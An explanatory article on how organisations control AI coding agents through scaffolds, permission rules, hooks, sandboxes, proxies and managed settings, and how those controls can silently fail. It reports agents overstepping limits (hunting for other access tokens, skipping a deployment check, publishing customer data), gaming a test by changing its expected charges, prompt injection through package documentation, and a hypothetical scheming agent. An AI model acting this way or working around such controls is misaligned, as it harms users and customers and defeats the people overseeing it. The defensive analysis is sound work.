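# Organisational policy and monitoring for AI coding agents used by employees

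## How employees use coding agents, and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by taking a series of actions, such as editing files and running commands. Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known examples. An employee describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent does it, often on the employee's computer and with the employee's access to files, internal systems and the internet. Organisations use policy to set what agents may do and monitoring to examine their actions. Both have become urgent because one short request can now set off dozens of actions that no one has reviewed beforehand.

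Developers already have agents write much of their code. For *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked over 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 how they had produced the previous month's code for work. On average, they estimated that agents had written about 47% of it entirely. This figure is imprecise because it relies on developers' own estimates, and the averages for code by agents, code with some AI help and code by hand add up to 112%, partly because JetBrains used the midpoints of answer brackets. Scaled to a total of 100%, the agents' share would be about 42%. Answers also varied widely, and only around 22% of developers attributed more than four fifths of their code to agents. At the high end, Anthropic claims in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged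 in May 2026.

Counts of finished work show a similar trend. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, says that agents started over 40% of pull requests (proposed changes that await review) in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. That figure covers the whole site, so it includes much more than employees' work, and GitHub sells an agent itself. Academic researchers have instead measured the share of projects that show any trace of an agent. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated it at 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026. A companion study of newer projects, *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found adoption more than twice as high, with strong signs that its method still missed some agent use.

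### One session, step by step

In an invented example, a company sells subscriptions, and its software retries a card payment when the first attempt times out. An automated test checks that a customer whose payment needed several attempts is charged only once. The test has begun to fail, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The request starts a session, which is one continuous run of the agent until the work ends.

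The model receives much more than the engineer's request. The scaffold (also called a harness) is the software that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its actions and can refuse them. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what OpenAI's Codex scaffold puts into the prompt: general instructions, the available tools, a description of the files and network addresses that commands may access, any standing instructions from the user or the project, the current folder, and finally the request. The scaffold sends all of this to the model, which returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which asks the scaffold to carry out an action.

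In the payment case, the model first outputs a tool call to run the failing test. The model cannot run anything by itself, so the scaffold starts the command on the engineer's machine, unless a permission rule, a sandbox or a hook stops it. The scaffold then adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The result is an error message, because the test depends on a package (a bundle of code written by outside programmers) that the machine lacks. The package simulates the passing of time. The model's next tool call is a command to download and install it.

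Now the test starts, and it fails because the customer has been charged twice. The agent finds the retry code and sees that every attempt uses a new transaction number, so the payment provider treats each retry as a new purchase. It edits the code to keep the same number across all attempts and runs the test again. This time the test reaches its last part, which contacts the provider's test server, and the server rejects the request because it lacks a valid key. The agent searches the project for the provider's name. One result is a file of credentials called payments.env, which includes a key to the live payment system.

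Suppose that the agent leaves the key alone. It ends its turn by reporting that the retry code is fixed and that the last check needs a test key. The engineer supplies one, the test passes, and the agent submits the change as a pull request for a colleague to review. Apart from the package and the key, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same process for a request to fix failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Throughout the session, the scaffold records each message, tool call and result in order in a file, called the session's trace.

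### Code completion, ordinary programs and agents

Code completion, the older form of AI help, suggests the next few lines as a person types. The person sees each suggestion, and it takes effect only if they accept it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) excludes such tools from its definition of a software agent, which must plan and act on its own, using tools, to reach a user's goal.

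In the payment case, the engineer saw only the request and the agent's reply. In between, the agent had installed code from the internet, changed a file and found a store of credentials. Even the search could expose a key, because the scaffold adds every result to the prompt, which is sent to whoever runs the model. For most companies, that is an outside provider. File edits are easy to reverse because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it, but Anthropic says no such copy exists for actions on databases and other remote systems.

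An ordinary program also runs without a person watching every step, but its code sets out what it can do. A colleague can read a build script, approve it once and expect it to follow the same instructions tomorrow. An agent's next action depends on the last result and how the model interprets it, so the organisation has no list of actions to approve in advance. If the engineer's machine had already had the package, the session would have gone differently from the second step. Sessions can also be long, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

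Some engineers watch the agent as it works. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who configured the agent beforehand, planned with it, followed its work as it ran and reviewed the outcome. But they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and their shortcuts included treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company and all were regular users, so the study is weak evidence of how common these habits are. Less experienced employees probably have more trouble overseeing agents.

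Coding agents have also moved away from asking a person about each action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026, as Willison reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In that mode, a model checks most of the agent's actions in the background and approves or refuses them in place of the employee.

### Five sources of harm

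Now suppose the agent copies the live key out of payments.env and runs the test with it, which sends charges to the real payment system. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An organisation also has to consider a fifth, that the employee may be the cause.

The simplest explanation is that the agent mistakes the live key for a test key, because nothing in the file's name marks it as live. Anthropic describes such mistakes as a misunderstanding of the "blast radius", meaning how far the effects of an action reach. The agent believes that a resource exists only for testing when other people depend on it. The agent can also make mistakes in the code itself. For example, it might repair the retries for payments that time out but cause customers to be charged twice when the connection drops, a case the test doesn't cover.

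Overreach is an action that an agent takes to complete its task but is not authorised to take. The agent has the facts right. For example, it may see that a file labels a key as live and use the key anyway to get a test past a rejected request. Anthropic's internal incident log includes a similar case, in which an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began to search environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another entry, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent repeated it with an option that skips the check. Better labels on keys and servers would prevent many errors, but they do little against overreach because the agent already knows what the key opens.

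A third possibility is that somebody else wrote the instruction. Suppose the agent opened the new package's documentation to learn how to use it, and the text included an instruction for coding agents to run all tests with production credentials and post the output to a certain web address. This is called prompt injection. It can work because documentation, error messages and web pages enter the same prompt as the engineer's request, and the model may follow instructions in any of them. The attacker could also have put hostile code in the package itself, and that code would run without any decision by the model.

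When an employee misuses an agent, the agent's actions look the same from the outside as when it oversteps on its own. The test server may be down with a release due, and the engineer tells the agent to use the live key although company rules forbid it. Or the engineer may want the key for private purposes and use the failing test as a pretext. In both cases the agent does as it was told. Anthropic leaves this case off its list, which is understandable because its tool is meant to stop an agent from doing what its user did not want, and the automatic reviewer checks the user's messages to establish what the user has authorised. The employer can rely less on those messages, because engineers can ask for things they have no right to authorise.

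The last possibility is that the agent is pursuing a goal that neither the engineer nor an attacker gave it. For instance, it might run the test to confirm that the key works because it means to keep a copy. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release. This is a developer's assessment of its own models, made when its automatic reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it doesn't cover later models. The specific incidents in the same account involve overreach and error, so an organisation that prepares only for a scheming model would usually be preparing for the wrong problem.

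In all five cases the scaffold receives the same command, which contains the name of a test and a key but no explanation. The rest of the session offers some clues, such as whether the engineer had mentioned the key or whether the agent had just read a suspicious page, but these seldom establish which case it is. An agent that has read planted instructions may still be overreaching on its own initiative, and a dishonest engineer can word a request to look like routine work.

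Anthropic concludes that the defence should be to block the action, whatever the cause. Nobody then needs to work out a motive while a command is waiting to run. This works best for actions that are wrong under almost any explanation, such as sending credentials to an unknown address. Running a test with a key is harder to judge, because whether it is wrong depends on rules, habits and requests that lie outside the command. A command of exactly the same form would be ordinary work if the engineer had pasted in a key that the company issues for this purpose and asked the agent to use it.

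### Permitted, typical and intended

An organisation can therefore ask three questions about any action: what do the rules and technical limits allow the agent to do, what does it usually do in this project and for this type of work, and what was it asked to do? The answer to the third question is the intended task, which is what the employee wanted done, within the limits that the employee and the organisation set. The three answers often agree, but in the payment case they differ at several points.

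The agent was permitted to open payments.env only because it works with the engineer's access, the engineer can read the file, and nobody had written a rule about it. The agent did not need the file to repair the retry code, and opening it was unusual, assuming that earlier sessions in the project had not done so. A company that checked only permissions would not have objected.

Agents often install packages, and the engineer would want this one because the test cannot start without it. But the company may still forbid the installation if its security staff have not examined the package. Which packages agents may install is a policy choice. For instance, according to Anthropic, the default rules of Claude Code's automatic reviewer let an agent install packages that the project's own list of requirements already names.

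The agent could have removed the failure less conspicuously by changing the number of charges the test expects from one to two, without repairing the retry code. Once the engineer had supplied the test key for the last part, the whole test would pass, and customers would still be charged twice. Agents edit test files every day, and in auto mode they can edit files inside the project folder without a call to the reviewer, because people can inspect those edits later. Neither the rules nor a comparison with past sessions would flag this edit. To find the fault, someone would have to compare the edit with what the engineer wanted, and an engineer who takes a passing test as proof may never do so.

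An unusual action can also be proper. Suppose that after the repair, the company decides to try one small charge on the live system, and the engineer gives the agent an approved key and asks it to make only that charge. Because no earlier session in the project has done anything similar, a monitor that relied only on the agent's past behaviour would wrongly flag the charge.

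## What the scaffold around the model controls

The model cannot run anything by itself, so the scaffold is the place to stop an action before it takes effect. Some parts of the scaffold only give the model instructions, which it may not follow, while others make certain actions impossible whatever the model produces. If a company writes "never use live keys" in a text file, the keys still work and the model could still use them.

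### Instruction files and the tool list

An instruction file is a text file that the scaffold adds to the prompt. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md, in which developers describe how their project works and what the agent should avoid. The file makes some tool calls more likely and others less likely, but it does not block or alter a call once the model has made it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that such instructions "don't change what Claude Code allows".

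Instructions are still useful because they can express wishes that rules cannot. In the payment case, a developer could tell the agent to fix the retry code without changing the expected number of charges. A rule can block all edits to the test file, but it cannot distinguish a proper edit from an improper one.

Models do not follow such text reliably, though. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested agents whose standing instructions conflicted with another value, for example convenience with security. Under adversarial pressure that appealed to security or privacy, the agents increasingly broke their instructions as the work went on. Haiku 4.5 complied strictly without this pressure but broke its instructions under it. The paper names only small models from 2025, so current flagship models may comply for longer.

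The tool list is a firmer control, and an administrator can shorten it. If a Claude Code rule denies a whole tool by name, the scaffold removes the tool from the prompt and the model can no longer call it. But tools overlap, so an agent without the web-fetching tool can still reach the internet if it can run shell commands (typed commands to the operating system). Few organisations will remove shell access, because the agent needs it to run tests.

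### Permission rules and hooks

Permission rules provide most of the control over shell commands. The scaffold checks them before it carries out a call. Claude Code looks first for a matching deny rule, then for an ask rule, which makes the call wait for approval, and then for an allow rule. It applies the first match it finds, even if a later rule is more specific. If a company denies every command for Amazon's cloud service, an employee's rule allowing one harmless command for that service has no effect.

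Claude Code enforces the rules, so the model cannot disregard them. According to Anthropic, an employee can install an extension that approves calls a deny rule refuses, if the company has deployed no managed settings and the employee has not signed in through a team or enterprise plan. After a refusal, the model can continue the session and try another route, which is one reason to forbid an outcome at several points.

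OpenAI's *Rules* explains that each Codex command rule gives the opening words of a command and one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbidden. When several rules match a command, Codex applies the most restrictive decision, so forbidden overrides prompt and prompt overrides allow.

Codex's command rules also apply to chained commands. Suppose a rule allows `git add`, which marks changed files for saving, and the model outputs `git add . && rm -rf /`, whose second half would delete everything on the machine. Codex splits the line into two commands and checks each one, so the permission for the first does not carry over to the second. If a line contains variables, loops or similar features, Codex instead treats it as a single command, which the `git add` rule does not match. OpenAI still labels these rules experimental.

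Rules of this type can guarantee only so much because they compare text. Anthropic's example is a rule that denies curl, a common program for exchanging data with web addresses. The rule blocks curl as the model usually writes it, but not the same program called in another form. Anthropic recommends a network boundary for this purpose, which works on the connection itself, however the command is worded. Rules about files have a similar gap. A rule against reading payments.env covers the agent's own reading tool and the file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a script that opens the file. Text rules are good at catching mistakes and habits, but they are weaker when an agent is looking for a way around an obstacle, or when planted instructions have told it to.

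A hook is a script that the scaffold runs at a fixed point, and it can examine more than a pattern can. The most useful point for control is just before a tool call. Claude Code passes the details of the call to the script, which can refuse it, have the user asked for approval or let it proceed. A company could write a hook that checks whether a key in a command belongs to the live system, or one that sends the call to an internal server for a decision. If the script returns nothing, the call goes on to the normal permission check. A hook can refuse a call that an allow rule permits, but deny rules still apply when a hook approves a call.

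The model cannot skip a hook, but a hook can still fail. Claude Code lets an administrator add a filter so that a hook runs only for certain commands, but Anthropic calls this filter "best-effort" and advises using permission rules for hard limits. Hooks that call a tool on another server fail open if that server is not connected, meaning that Claude Code reports an error and goes ahead with the action.

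### The sandbox and the network proxy

A sandbox limits the files and network addresses that an agent's commands can reach. The operating system enforces these limits while a command runs, so they hold "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains. Programs that the command starts inherit the same limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* similarly explains that Codex users can rely on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

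How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can write to the project folder and a few others, but by default they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. An administrator has to list the files that commands must not read. Codex keeps some folders inside the project read-only, including the one that holds its own configuration, so that a sandboxed command cannot loosen the agent's settings.

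According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while the agent's own file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. The sandbox is off by default and does not work on native Windows. If it cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it, unless the organisation has configured Claude Code to exit instead.

When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask to retry it outside the sandbox. Usually the employee or an automatic reviewer decides whether to allow the retry, but if an allow rule already matches the command, it runs without a prompt. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should switch off the option to retry commands outside it.

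Employees can also widen their own file access in the sandbox. The University of Vermont warns its staff that the sandbox merges file rules from different sources and that permission to read overrides a prohibition. Users cannot override a centrally set deny rule this way, but the rule works on the text of a command. Each control compensates for the other's weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both.

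Sandboxed commands must send their traffic through a network proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved addresses. In Claude Code the list starts empty. A command that needs a new address triggers a request for approval, unless the organisation has locked the list, in which case the proxy refuses the connection. The proxy checks the destination's name but does not decrypt the traffic. It can therefore keep source code from reaching an unapproved site, but it cannot distinguish an ordinary upload from a leak when both go to an approved one.

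Codex starts with network access off. Its proxy is a separate setting that restricts network access but doesn't grant it. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if network access is on and the proxy is off, commands can connect to anything, which an administrator might not expect.

An organisation can also keep secrets out of the agent's environment. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup phase can use secrets to install what the project needs, and Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts. If the payment company worked this way and kept the live key out of the project's files, the agent could not find the key.

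### What Codex can do and when it must ask

In Codex, the sandbox mode determines what the agent is technically able to do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. In read-only mode, the agent can inspect files. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run commands in the project folder, and full access removes these limits. Under the "untrusted" approval policy, the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under "never", it doesn't ask.

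Because the access and approval settings are independent, the risk of setting approval to "never" depends on how much access the agent has. In read-only mode, the agent can only read and doesn't ask for approval, which suits automated checks. OpenAI advises against combining "never" with full access, which lets the agent act without limits or approval. The usual setting for a project under version control is workspace-write with on-request approval. In the payment case, Codex would then edit the retry code without asking but stop for approval before downloading the missing package, because the download needs the network.

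The command rules decide which commands may run outside the sandbox. An allow rule in Codex therefore lifts the sandbox's technical limits for the command it covers, as well as sparing the employee an approval request. An automatic reviewer changes less, because it only answers requests that the employee would otherwise have answered and leaves the sandbox's limits in place.

### MCP servers and subagents

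Some tool calls go to programs that the scaffold does not control. An MCP server, for example, offers an agent further tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A company might use one to let agents search its customer database. In Claude Code, calls to these tools still pass through permission rules and hooks, which identify each tool by name. An administrator can therefore block a single tool or everything a server offers, and the model cannot get around the block.

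Once an MCP tool call goes through, the server carries it out with whatever access the server has, and the agent's sandbox does not contain it. Codex always requires approval for an MCP tool that its server labels destructive, but this safeguard depends on the server's author having labelled the tool correctly.

A subagent is an agent that the main agent starts to do part of a job, such as searching a large project. If the controls applied only to the main agent, it could bypass them by using a subagent. In Claude Code, the same hooks run inside subagents, and the data they receive identifies the subagent that made the call. Administrators can also forbid particular subagents.

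### One command through the layers

In the payment case, suppose the agent runs the last part of the test with the live key. The company uses Claude Code with the sandbox on, and its instruction file includes a rule that agents use only test keys.

The model had that instruction in its prompt and produced the command anyway, perhaps because it mistook the live key for a test key. The shell tool is on its list, so the call reaches the company's hook. The hook would refuse any command that contained a live key, but the test program loads the key from payments.env itself, so the key isn't in the command and the hook returns nothing. The permission rules come next. No deny or ask rule matches, and an allow rule lets the agent run tests.

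The scaffold now starts the command inside the sandbox, and the test program opens payments.env, which the default settings allow. If an administrator had listed the file as unreadable, the operating system would have blocked the read and the test would have stopped. The test then tries to contact the live payment system. The company has approved only the provider's test server and has locked the list, so the proxy refuses the connection and no customer is charged. The scaffold returns the error to the model, which can report the problem or try something else.

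The proxy stopped the charge using only the destination address, without any information about the key, the task or the reason for the command. If the provider had used one address for both test and live payments, the charge would have gone through, and the company would have needed the restriction on the file to stop it.

### Why approving a model is not enough

Many of these controls exist only in some scaffolds or work differently from one scaffold to another. This is one reason for a policy to name the scaffold as well as the model. Another is that the same model behaves differently in different scaffolds, even when the technical controls are off.

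Even the success rate on harmless work depends on the scaffold. In *V³AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 212 harmless software tasks, four times each. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 95.3% of the tasks on all four attempts when run in Mini-SWE-agent, a very simple scaffold, but 83.5% in OpenCode, a fuller one. Buyers therefore can't judge how well an agent will perform from the model alone. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, likewise argues that the scaffold is "part of the measured object".

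Scaffolds also change how a model works. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) classified the actions in 143,209 agent runs. Claude Opus 4.7 made 37.0% of its edits with the dedicated editing tool in a generic scaffold and 92.4% in Claude Code, partly because scaffolds offer different tools. Their classifier agreed with a panel of six language models on the main type of action in 82.4% of the cases they checked, but classification errors are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A company's rule or hook attached to the editing tool would therefore cover nearly all of the model's edits in Claude Code, but little more than a third in the generic scaffold.

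The best evidence on harmful conduct also comes from Feng and colleagues. They paired each of 212 harmless tasks with a version that contains a trap, such as a request to weaken a protection or a malicious instruction hidden in a file. The harmless version shows whether the agent can do that type of work. They ran 11 models in up to five scaffolds, four times per task, and used programs to check whether harm had occurred, for example whether a secret had reached an outside server. They counted a task as harmful if any of the four runs did harm, and excluded tasks if the agent failed the harmless version even once.

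The table shows the percentage of the remaining tasks on which six of the models did harm. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not run.

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4 | 77.0 | 42.7 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 38.0 | 36.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8 | 24.3 | 33.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8 | 63.6 | – | 56.5 | 57.4 |
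| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.2 | – | 52.8 | 50.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7 | – | 20.9 | 23.7 | 27.7 |

GLM-5.3 did harm on 28.4% of tasks in Mini-SWE-agent and on 77.0% in Codex. It was equally competent in both, passing 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks. The researchers had switched off Claude Code's permission checks and Codex's approvals and sandbox, so enforcement cannot explain the difference. The remaining possible explanations are the scaffold's instructions, its tools and the way it runs the agent.

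Two runs suggest that an instruction meant to keep an agent from giving up too early can also weaken its caution, though not every time. In the first, a user asked Kimi K3, running in Codex, to make a company's internal support files downloadable without a login and to publish the release. The model recognised that this would expose customer data and considered pausing. But Codex had put an approval policy of "never" and an instruction to work autonomously into its prompt. The model cited both, concluded that it could not stop to ask, and published the files. In the second run, with the same setup, Kimi K3 decided that the instruction did not excuse bypassing safety judgement, and stopped.

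GLM-5.3 is an outlier. For each of the other ten models, the best and worst scaffolds differ by roughly 6 to 15 percentage points, much less than the differences between models. In Codex alone, rates range from 24.3% to 94.8% across models. No scaffold is the safest for every model. Claude Code has the lowest rate for Opus 4.8 and the highest for Qwen3.8-Max. A company therefore cannot pick the best model and the best scaffold separately and assume the pair will do well.

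*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models directly and through three scaffolds. Each scaffold adds its own internal prompts, so the study can attribute an effect only to the scaffold as a whole, not to a specific part. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) found larger shifts outside software work. Under an attack that adapts to the model's replies, GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of harmful requests on its own and with 38% to 60% inside scientific agents. Other comparisons in that study were mixed, and some scaffolds made a model safer.

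Policy should therefore approve a model version, a scaffold and their settings together. Claude Code lets an organisation set much of this in one place, including lists of permitted and blocked models. Anthropic explains that an entry for Claude Opus 5 also permits later versions such as Opus 5.5, unless the administrator asks for exact matching. The effort level, which controls how much a model reasons, can also affect how often it checks its work. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Opus 4.8 in Claude Code averaged 31.3 actions per task at low effort and 54.4 at the highest level they tested. It inspected the state of the project after its final edit in 12.7% of runs at low effort and 66.8% at the highest. An organisation can cap the effort level in the same settings, but a cap chosen to save money may also reduce this checking.

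### Whether better training makes the scaffold less important

Scaffold controls may just be making up for models that are not yet good enough, and the figures from Feng and colleagues support this objection. Claude Opus 4.6 did harm on 52.8% of tasks in Claude Code, and its successor Opus 4.8 on 20.9%, with permission checks off in both cases. No change of scaffold in the table reduced harm as much for either model. Training can also change behaviour that no rule describes, such as rewriting a test so that it passes. Permission prompts interrupt people, and some tools don't work in a sandbox.

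But 20.9% is still about one task in five. These tasks were built to trap an agent, and one bad run in four was enough for a task to count, so the rate in everyday work is surely far lower, but an organisation with thousands of sessions a day will still meet some traps. Good conduct in one scaffold may also fail to carry over to another. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model trained in one scaffold may still behave in undesired ways in another, and the results for GLM-5.3 show how much behaviour can differ between two scaffolds.

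A cautious model can also misjudge its own precautions. In one task, an agent correctly suspected that a program was malicious and tested it on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". The folder did not limit where the program could write, and the researchers later found ten junk files in the real project. The operating system should enforce such limits.

Training helps even less when an employee asks for something they have no right to authorise, because a model that follows instructions well will follow that request too.

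Better training is a good reason to interrupt employees less often, but a much weaker reason to remove a sandbox or a list of approved addresses, which rarely get in the way of an agent that stays within its task. Feng and colleagues did not test the scaffolds in their stricter modes, so their results do not show how much harm these controls prevent.

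## How one policy is applied across people, products and machines

The proxy in the payment case blocked the live charge only because someone had locked the list of approved addresses on that engineer's computer. A new colleague who installed Claude Code without the company's settings would have no sandbox, and only the permission check or an automatic reviewer could stop the command. An organisation therefore needs a way to apply the same limits to every agent its employees run. Each vendor has built one, but some details of how these work can disable a rule without warning.

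### What a policy has to cover

Suppose the payment company decides that no agent may read payments.env or contact the live payment system. The rule should bind contractors and managers as well as the engineer who repaired the retries. It should apply in Codex and GitHub Copilot if employees also use those, and wherever the agent runs, whether on a laptop, in a vendor's cloud or on the server that tests new code overnight. Changes to the rule should reach sessions that are already open, and software updates should not undo the rule. A company can meet one of these requirements and fail another, for instance by covering every employee's laptop but missing every session in the cloud.

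How strictly the rule is enforced depends on how the company implements it. A sentence in the staff handbook or an instruction file works only if people and models follow it. A default sets a starting value that the employee can change, while a requirement is a setting that the scaffold prevents the employee from changing.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* explains that Codex administrators write defaults and requirements in separate files. Codex reapplies the defaults each time it starts, but employees can change them during a session. If an employee picks a value that a requirement forbids, Codex falls back to a permitted one and notifies them. A company that puts workspace-write in the defaults file therefore sets only the initial value for each session. To rule out full access, it has to use the requirements file.

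Other products use one name for both enforced settings and defaults. In Claude Code, managed settings are deployed by the organisation and meant to override the employee's own. Most of them do, but Anthropic says that a managed model is only a default, and an employee can choose another for a session unless the administrator also deploys a list of available models. Employees can also add to managed allow rules unless the administrator turns on a separate setting that makes Claude Code ignore everyone else's rules. Copilot has one setting for the permission mode in which new sessions start and another that forbids the mode without approvals. An administrator who sets only the starting mode may wrongly believe that employees can't switch to the mode without approvals.

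### How the settings reach a machine

All three products accept settings by three routes. The vendor's server can deliver them after the employee signs in. The company can also send them through device management (MDM), the software IT departments use to configure company computers remotely, or place a file in a system folder. The server route is the easiest to set up and works on computers the company doesn't manage. Settings stored on the device by the other two routes don't depend on a download, and the operating system can stop the employee from changing them.

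When a company delivers settings by more than one route, the product has to decide which ones apply. Codex and Claude Code rank the vendor's server above device management, and device management above the file. Copilot puts device management first. How a product treats the settings in lower-ranked sources matters more than the ranking itself. For each field, Codex uses the value from the highest-ranked source that sets it. Claude Code by default uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most of the settings in the others.

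GitHub's *Deploy managed Copilot settings via MDM in VS Code and CLI* (2026) stated in July that the highest-priority source of Copilot settings "wins outright". Within months, GitHub changed this for permission rules, according to its more recent *Enterprise managed settings*. A ban from any source now applies, and an operation can skip the approval prompt only if every source that has an allow list permits it. For some other keys, such as those for exporting usage records, Copilot still takes the whole block from the highest-priority source.

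| | Codex | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, highest first | Server, device management, file | Server, device management, file | Device management, server, file |
| How sources combine | Field by field | Highest source alone, with exceptions; merging is optional | Highest source on most keys; bans from all sources add up |
| Different settings for groups | Yes, but only the first matching group counts | Yes, on Enterprise plans | Yes, for keys that the company opens to teams |
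| If the download fails | Uses a valid saved copy; OpenAI's accounts conflict on what happens without one | Uses a saved copy; without one, continues without the server's settings | Can fall back to a saved copy |

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether groups can have separate settings in Claude Code. On its page about server-managed settings, Anthropic says that everyone in the organisation gets the same ones and that settings for separate groups "are not yet supported". The table follows the newer version of Anthropic's general page on managed settings, which offers group settings on Enterprise plans. A company on any plan can still give groups different policies by deploying different files or device profiles to their computers.

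### How a rule can disappear

In Codex, an administrator can write requirements for groups of employees and put the groups in order, and Codex applies only the first policy that matches. Suppose the engineer in the payment case is both a contractor and a member of the payments team. The contractor policy comes first and allows only the read-only sandbox mode, while the payments team policy comes later and allows only on-request approval. The engineer is then confined to read-only mode but can set the approval policy to anything, including "never". The administrator probably expects both restrictions to apply.

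This does little harm while the agent can only read. If the administrator had put the payments team first, the engineer would have on-request approval and no limit on the sandbox mode. The engineer could then choose full access, where the agent has no boundary to cross and so little reason to ask for approval. To avoid this, the company can repeat its whole baseline in every group's policy. It can also put the baseline in device management or a file, because Codex fills empty fields from those sources, but never from a later group.

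By default, Claude Code takes its settings from the highest-priority source that contains a policy and ignores lower sources, even on matters that the chosen source leaves open. An administrator can therefore disable a rule by accident. Suppose the IT department deploys a file to every laptop with a rule that denies reading payments.env. Later, another administrator sets a default model for the company in Anthropic's web console, and nothing else. The console is now the highest source with a policy in it, so Claude Code ignores the deny rule in the file.

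Claude Code doesn't warn anyone when it skips a policy source. An employee who runs the status command can see which source it chose and which it skipped, but an administrator has to think to ask. On a new laptop that cannot reach Anthropic's server, the file is the only policy, so the deny rule works. Once the laptop connects, Claude Code uses the server's policy instead of the file, and the rule stops working.

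The same mistake does no damage in the other two products. In Codex, a server policy that sets only the web search mode leaves the device's list of forbidden files in place. In Copilot, a deny rule from any managed source blocks the operation for everyone the rule reaches.

Anthropic offers an option to merge the sources, which makes Claude Code apply every source that an administrator controls. Claude Code combines lists, takes the strictest value for locks, and for most other keys uses the value from the higher source. The administrator must set the option in the highest source the machine receives, because a lower source cannot turn merging on. The option requires Claude Code version 2.1.242 or later. Merging adds permissions as well as bans, so a company should check the lower sources before turning it on. For example, if an old file on some laptops lets agents run a risky command, merging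 adds that rule to the policy.

Even when it does not merge settings, Claude Code reads certain keys from every source that an administrator controls. These include the lock on approved network addresses, the list of banned MCP servers (in recent versions) and the cap on effort, for which the lowest value applies. If the IT department's file had locked the network addresses, the lock and the addresses would have stayed in force after the change in the console. But Anthropic's list of these exceptions does not include the key that turns on the sandbox, and an address lock does little to restrict shell commands unless a sandbox is running. An administrator who relies on the exceptions therefore has to check each key.

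Copilot's team settings can cause a similar problem. A company can let teams replace its sandbox settings, but only as a whole block. Suppose the company's default turns the sandbox on and forbids commands from leaving it. A team writes its own block to add a ban on local network access, and copies only the line that turns the sandbox on. The ban on leaving the sandbox no longer applies to that team's members, although the team meant to be stricter.

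### When the policy does not arrive

When a control cannot be loaded, it fails open if the software runs without it and fails closed if the software stops. The difference matters every time the software starts if its settings come from a vendor's server, because the download can fail.

Claude Code applies the copy of the organisation's settings that it saved after the last successful download, and checks for changes every hour. On a computer with no saved copy, it waits up to five seconds for the settings if the employee has just signed in. Otherwise it opens the session while the download continues, so an agent can work briefly without the restrictions. If the download fails, Claude Code warns the employee in interactive sessions and continues under whatever settings the device has.

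An administrator can change this with a setting that makes Claude Code exit unless it has just downloaded the policy. If the setting comes from the server, a new computer does not have it when Claude Code first starts. Anthropic therefore also lets companies deliver it through device management or a file, and the setting applies even when server settings override everything else on the device. Anthropic can also impose a similar requirement on a company's accounts.

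Copilot has a setting with the same name and nearly the same effect. When it is on and the current policy can't be downloaded, Copilot's command-line tool and desktop app restrict the affected operations rather than use an old copy, while the editor VS Code blocks Copilot's features until the download succeeds. Other parts of Copilot handle failures in their own ways. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) says that a malformed list of approved MCP servers blocks servers. But if a company restricts MCP servers only through its registry, a catalogue of approved ones, Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* warns that nothing restricts them if the first download of that policy fails. It also warns that a hook that times out fails open, even when the company has made it mandatory.

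OpenAI's statements conflict on what Codex does when it cannot get the requirements. According to its documentation, delivery is "best-effort", and without a valid saved copy Codex tries several times to download the requirements and then continues without them. But according to a comment in the Codex source code, which an unofficial mirror reproduces, Codex refuses to load its configuration for Business and Enterprise accounts in that case. The same mirror shows that OpenAI (2026) made this change in February for the command-line tool and planned to extend it later, so the documentation may be out of date. A company can check how its own version behaves by clearing the saved copy on a test machine, blocking the download and starting Codex.

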